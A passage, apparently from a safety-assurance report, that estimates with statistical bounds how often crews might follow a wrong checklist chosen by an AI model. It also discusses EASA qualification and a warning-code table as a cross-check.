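| The airline will find recurring errors | It logs every answer and reviews a random sample | A rare error may take months to appear |

By the rule of three, 4,000 answers without an error support an average error rate below about 1 in 1,300. If 5 of 100 crews missed a planted error, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. Together, these bounds suggest with at least 90% confidence that crews would follow a wrong checklist less than once in 13,000 uses. This holds only if the planted errors were as convincing as the assistant's real ones and the test questions resembled those that crews ask.

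The airline also tested 100 crews without the assistant, and three of them used a wrong checklist. The 95% range for that result starts at about 0.6%, or 1 in 160. If the simulator faults were as hard to tell apart as those in the 4,000 questions, the assistant is a clear improvement on average.

However, the average could hide a high error rate on one checklist. If the assistant answers ten questions about a fault correctly, its error rate for that fault could still be 26%. If crews miss 10% of those errors, they could follow the wrong checklist about once in every 40 uses. The team should therefore ask many more questions about faults that could kill people quickly and about pairs of checklists with similar names.

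Under EASA's principle, the developer has a good case for lighter evidence about how the assistant copies text, because software independently verifies all of the text displayed. Nothing fully verifies the assistant's choice of checklist. The crew's check is valuable, but it missed five in 100 planted errors, so the part of the assistant that chooses the checklist still needs qualification.

The airline could remove some of that doubt with a fixed table that links each warning code to its checklist. Many modern airliners already display the matching procedure automatically. The tablet could then show a checklist only if the table and the assistant agreed. But the assistant would add little to the table for those warnings. It would be most useful for problems that have no warning code, such as a burning smell or an unusual vibration. An authority could approve the assistant for coded warnings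 first and have it show only the manual's index for everything else until the developer has tested those harder cases with crews.
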